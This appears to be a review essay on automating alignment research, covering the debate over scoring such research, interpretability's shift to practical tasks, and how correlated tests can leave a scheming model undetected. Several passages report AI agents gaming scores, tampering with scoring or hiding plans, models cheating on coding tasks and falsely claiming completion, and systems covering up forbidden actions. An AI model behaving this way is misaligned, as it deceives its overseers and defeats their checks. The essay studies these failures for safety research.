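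### Problems the August study leaves open

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure. Their agents did not work on the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues worry about most. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a company would normally do before releasing a model.

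Some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, so agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict how the next generation of models will fail from the failures of earlier ones, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Either would help only after someone had seen the failure or a similar one.

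Slow experiments are another obstacle. Each of the five agents tested about 30 methods in a run, because training took only half an hour. If a fault appears only after an AI agent has worked for several days, the research agents might have time for only one attempt in the same period. Tests of capability often give quicker feedback, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability even if agents do both kinds of research equally well. Chen and colleagues propose training models to predict which experiments will succeed, so that agents can reserve slow experiments for the most promising ideas.

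The 39 cases of cheating came from agents that were not trying very hard to avoid detection. A more determined agent could tamper with the scoring, cherry-pick its results or fit its methods to the hidden data, and would have no reason to write down its plans. Chen and colleagues suggest that automated researchers could also search for better ways to monitor an untrustworthy AI, using benchmarks from control research as the score, and raise scores for how faithfully an agent's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. Agents would then improve the safeguards meant to catch agents like themselves, and people would have to check that work without relying only on the scores.

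## The argument over giving alignment research a score

AI agents can now raise many of the scores that alignment researchers give them, so it matters more whether those scores are worth raising. Researchers were already arguing in 2025 about whether alignment should have scores at all. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks proposed judging auditing tools by how much they help an AI agent find planted faults. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied in the comments that a numbers-go-up science is a contradiction in terms.

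### Ngo's objection

Ngo draws on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists usually solve puzzles using the concepts their field accepts, and that occasionally a revolution replaces those concepts. Ngo thinks great science is mostly revolutionary, and that nobody can put the old and new concepts on one numerical scale. If physicists just after Galileo had chosen some metrics to improve, he writes, they would have missed most of the later progress, because they had no idea which metrics mattered. Predicting which open problems evolution or special relativity would solve was about as hard as inventing the theories.

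Ngo also thinks a score would draw alignment researchers away from their most useful work. He believes alignment is a serious problem largely because machine learning researchers improve numbers without trying to develop deep explanations of how artificial minds work. He thinks alignment researchers should supply those explanations, and that they are unlikely to do so by copying the fields that neglected them. He wants junior researchers to see their job as understanding misalignment better than anyone else. He expects any proxy someone else gives them to be bad, and he believes bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people.

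Marks had complained that newcomers don't know what to work on, and that researchers mostly learn whether a project succeeded from how others receive the paper. Ngo thinks newcomers to a confusing field should be unsure. He also denies that good scientists depend on their peers' approval, since they get feedback from reality with every experiment and the best of them can judge their own work. He argues that science advances because people are free to ignore the consensus and test their theories with new predictions, and that someone who knows in advance which numbers to predict is doing engineering.

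### Marks's reply

Marks agrees that bad metrics are worse than none. He thinks the same of badly chosen research problems, and says he sends colleagues irritable messages when he believes they are pulling the field in the wrong direction. But he had proposed one specific score, rather than calling for metrics in general, and he wanted Ngo to explain what was wrong with it. He had proposed it after thinking hard about what auditing is and making several technical advances in auditing.

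Marks also thinks that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. For example, in 1945 atomic physicists showed their theories were sound by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. A researcher can pick the problem after having the insight, but Marks prefers problems that a field sets in advance because they also guide other people's work. Those problems could become irrelevant if the field's concepts change.

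That danger applies to any problem set in advance, whether the answer is a number or a yes or no, so Marks says that Ngo's argument from Kuhn counts against all concrete problems. Rejecting only those with numerical answers requires a further reason, and Ngo's was the record of the rest of machine learning. Marks answered that reinforcement learning researchers have found out a good deal about exploration and learning, and that they shouldn't be blamed for failing to explain the psychology of the systems they train, just as physicists aren't blamed for failing to explain society.

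### What alignment research has shown so far

Emergent misalignment, one of the best-known recent discoveries in alignment, supports Ngo's argument. Betley and colleagues found it by accident, and a researcher trying to raise an existing score would have had no reason to look for it. Researchers could turn it into a measurable task, such as the test Marks suggests for auditing tools, only after it had been discovered.

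*AuditBench* gives Marks some support, because its score showed that some tools' output looked revealing but did not help an agent. Researchers who judged those tools by reading their output would probably have kept recommending them.

The harm a bad metric does depends on how people respond when it rises. The developers of the perplexity-based auditing tool took their high score on *AuditBench* as a warning about the test models, so the flawed score did little damage. AI agents told to maximise a score are less likely to question it, as some runs at Arcadia Impact showed. Another commenter on Marks's proposal recommended always remembering that the number may not measure what people think it does. Sparse autoencoders, for example, detect features, and dangerous thinking might take a form that features do not capture.

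Ngo's general argument doesn't show that success at auditing is a bad thing to measure. The more specific objections, such as doubts about whether planted faults resemble natural ones, weaken Marks's proposal more.

### Is alignment engineering?

A third participant in the discussion argued that alignment is an engineering project with some science attached. People want AI systems with certain properties, and engineers can sometimes achieve those properties before scientists understand them. The commenter also turned Ngo's point about consensus into an argument for a score. Scientists can ignore their peers because others can usually check a prediction easily. If alignment results are hard to check, only the leading figures can evaluate anyone's work and everyone else has to trust them, though a good score would reduce that dependence.

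The point about dependence is convincing, at least for research on today's models. The comparison with engineering works less well for more powerful systems. People built steam engines before they had a theory of heat, but they could see whether an engine ran, and they could keep building engines after a boiler burst. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. With a system that might cause a catastrophe, engineers would have to reason from indirect tests, and they would need the kind of understanding Ngo is asking for to do that well.

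### Interpretability's turn to practical tasks

Interpretability researchers have faced this choice. Many hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks by breaking each one into parts that people could understand and explaining how those parts produce its behaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from that ambition over the previous year. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and measures its progress on proxy tasks using current models.

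The approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also changed the choice of methods. Researchers first try simple techniques, such as prompting a model, steering it or reading its written reasoning, and design something more complicated only if these fail. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that Anthropic's experiment on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had influenced him. Anthropic's researchers got a useful answer about a safety test without fully explaining how the network works.

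A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, which proved difficult. It now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science of how models think and generalise.

Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than measurement. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Such an investigation can succeed or fail, but there is no obvious way to score it. Anthropic's interpretability team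 has therefore become more practical without organizing its work around raising a score.

Both teams have given up complete understanding as their main goal. Such understanding might show what a model would do in situations too dangerous to test, which success on a proxy task cannot show. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued, much like Ngo, that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that this would have been harder still if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* adds that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks ought to be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built.

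*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly endorses the practical approach, warns that Goodhart's law applies to these proxy tasks too. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is harsher, arguing that measuring practical success drives out the search for understanding. Its example is tools that translate a network's internal activity into text. Nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given explanation, and the tools may describe thoughts the model never had.

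That criticism applies to Anthropic, which runs monitors based on such tools. Lindsey's team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Still, the decision to change course looks reasonable given the evidence. Interpretability tools added little to plain conversation in *AuditBench*, and they did not help agents predict what caused natural behaviours. Those results are evidence against the current tools, but weaker evidence about whether a longer effort at full understanding would have succeeded. Fewer people can now find out, because the two teams are working on other things.

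### Which parts of research can have a score

Carlsmith divides research into number-go-up work, normal science and conceptual work, which helps to show where scores are useful. In alignment, number-go-up work includes reducing sycophancy and raising the performance gap recovered (PGR).

Normal sciences such as biology have made steady progress without a single score to measure it. Carlsmith credits this progress to experiments, which test ideas against reality, and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. His examples of such work in alignment include the discovery of emergent misalignment and the first auditing game. Alignment researchers can inspect and alter any part of a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer, which gives them an advantage over neuroscientists, who have limited access to the brain.

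Conceptual work is work that people can check only by thinking and arguing, such as philosophy and long-range forecasting. In alignment, it includes describing how a future system might cause harm, defining terms such as "agent", and deciding whether a collection of evidence shows that a system is safe. People have a much weaker record of reaching agreement on these questions than on questions they can check in other ways.

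Carlsmith classifies research by how people check the result, not by the thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research. This limits what Ngo's examples can prove. Nobody could have designed a score in advance that would have led to relativity or evolution, but scientists could check both theories afterwards. A field with good experiments can do without a score, but the difficult cases have neither a score nor good experiments.

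Carlsmith hopes that AI agents will do huge amounts of the measurable and experimental work, and that this will help people evaluate the conceptual work. If developers kept recent string theory results out of a model's training data, physicists from other specialities could try to reproduce those results with the model's help, and researchers could see which ways of supervising it worked. Researchers could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people notice them. For forecasting, he suggests having an AI predict what will happen in a simulated society, then running the simulation to check the predictions.

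Carlsmith would also study how models generalise from easy tasks to harder ones that people can still check, and use the pattern to estimate their performance on tasks nobody can check. These experiments all need a known answer somewhere, so the step from the hardest checkable task to an uncheckable one is still an inference. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts without first making major conceptual advances. But he accepts that somebody would still have to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement about whether that AI was safe.

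### Confident and wrong without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues think this judgement could go badly wrong even if every AI involved is trying to help. They imagine a company that uses each generation of AI agents to help align the next. Agents and people study the new model and produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor. The argument sets sabotage aside and assumes that the first agents are not scheming.

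The argument starts from tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to judge. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down a rule for it. But experts judging how much an experiment on a small model organism reveals about a far more capable model may share the same mistaken view and have no result to correct them.

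Training on research tasks partly rewards human approval, so agents learn to produce work that looks right to reviewers. The remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to check for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. As agents take on more of the work, they may start designing their own metrics, and a hidden flaw in a metric would affect every later study that tried to improve scores on it.

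Models already produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29 per cent of samples. People can catch most of these cases, but they may not catch misleading work from later agents on questions where nobody can check the answer by running code.

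Even if every study is correct, people can combine the results badly. Studies by copies of one model may share its blind spots, and studies that use the same method or theory can all fail together. Someone who treats these studies as independent will be far too confident in the combined result.

### Ten tests that share an assumption

A small calculation shows how large this error can be. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is scheming, and agents run ten tests on it. A harmless model always passes each test, and a scheming model passes each one half of the time. The new model passes all ten. (All the figures here are invented.)

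If the tests were independent, a scheming model would pass all ten with probability

0.5^10 ≈ 0.001.

By Bayes' rule, the chance that this model is scheming would then be

(0.1 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 9,000.

Now suppose that all ten tests assume a scheming model would mention its plans somewhere in its written reasoning, and there is a 20 per cent chance that this is false. If it is false, a scheming model passes every test. If it is true, a scheming model passes each test 37.5 per cent of the time. Each test taken alone still lets half of scheming models through, exactly as its report states. But the probability that a scheming model passes all ten is now

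0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375^10 ≈ 0.2,

and the chance that this model is scheming is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.022,

or about 1 in 46. That is 200 times the first estimate, although nobody lied and no single test was wrong about its own accuracy.

After another ninety passes on tests of the same kind, the chance of scheming would still be about 2.2 per cent, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is false. Passing one further test that did not rely on the assumption, and also let half of scheming models through, would lower it to 1.1 per cent. A company that counted successful tests would treat the ninety passes as much stronger evidence than the single pass.

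### Proposed remedies and replies

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make agents better at such judgements, and both have gaps. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and trust the skill to carry over, but they would need to evaluate the original task to confirm that it had. They could also use scalable oversight to break a hard question into easier ones. Some of the pieces would still call for judgement, and methods such as debate assume the pieces fit together like steps in a deduction. These methods were not designed to combine uncertain results that depend on one another.

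One of their suggested research projects would itself create a score. One agent would replace a large body of research with a few new studies, and another would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. More accurate predictions would give the new studies a higher score. People would have less to read and fewer overlapping results to untangle. But if the original studies all shared a false assumption, new studies that reproduced it would still score well.

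Some readers of the paper thought it exaggerated the danger of false confidence. One replied that people who know AI-generated research is unreliable will give it less weight. Millions of papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would, so the main harm would be wasted effort. Careful readers would plausibly do this, but it protects a company only if its staff discount the evidence by roughly the right amount. In the example above, they would have to know that the risk was 200 times as large as it appeared.

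Another commenter, who works on verifying physical AI systems, said that engineers in that field list the situations a system might meet and measure how many their tests have covered. Alignment researchers could do the same, which would turn part of a fuzzy judgement into a number. The commenter accepted that this would not solve the problem of correlated evidence or show whether a test was relevant to alignment.

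A third reader thought the paper had missed a deeper difficulty. The reader's examples, from finance and aviation, support Ngo's view that a field can improve its measurements for years while asking the wrong question. Before 2008, analysts priced bundles of loans using correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. Testing the models on more data from that period would not have revealed the problem. In the 1980s and 1990s, aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. Specialists in human behaviour from outside the engineering teams had to point out that pilots were losing track of what the automation was doing.

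### Agents without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how agents perform when no program can score the result. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the structure and control of the characters that language models can adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike its training set. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use, further credits for running experiments and full web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

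They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including surveying earlier research, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their early ideas also resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped the ambitious ones within about ten hours, after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent studying characters had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Its reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

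The agents could ask AI reviewers for comments, and the reviewers found many of the faults that human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the research. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Chen and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.8 in August, when agents trying to raise benchmark scores beat the best human ideas on seven alignment failures. The two studies differ in many ways, and a publishable answer to an open question is a higher standard than a better score on a small model. The contrast still fits Carlsmith's division, because the agent's engineering skill was much the same in both studies and it did well in the one where it could try something, see a score and try again.

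Having the agents work without a score had one advantage, as Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents also dropped attractive claims that their experiments failed to support, but they gave too much weight to the most lenient of their AI reviewers.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, so the failure was not limited to one model. Both companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

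AI reviewers might eventually provide the missing score, since developers could train agents to produce research that a reliable reviewer approves of. The agent's own reviewer never recommended accepting either paper in about fifteen rounds of revision. Both papers were bad, so this was correct, but Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether the reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. Human reviewers are not very consistent either. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers.

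*Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that benchmarks for research agents usually compare an agent's work with something a person has already done, such as a published result or a reference solution. Without such a comparison, a paper can look sound to an AI reviewer even if nobody ran the experiments as described. The benchmark instead has an expert write criteria for each open problem and break them down into narrow questions. A program can then add up the answers, but the score is only as good as the expert's idea of what a solution would look like, and Ngo complains that nobody has that idea in advance for the most important problems.
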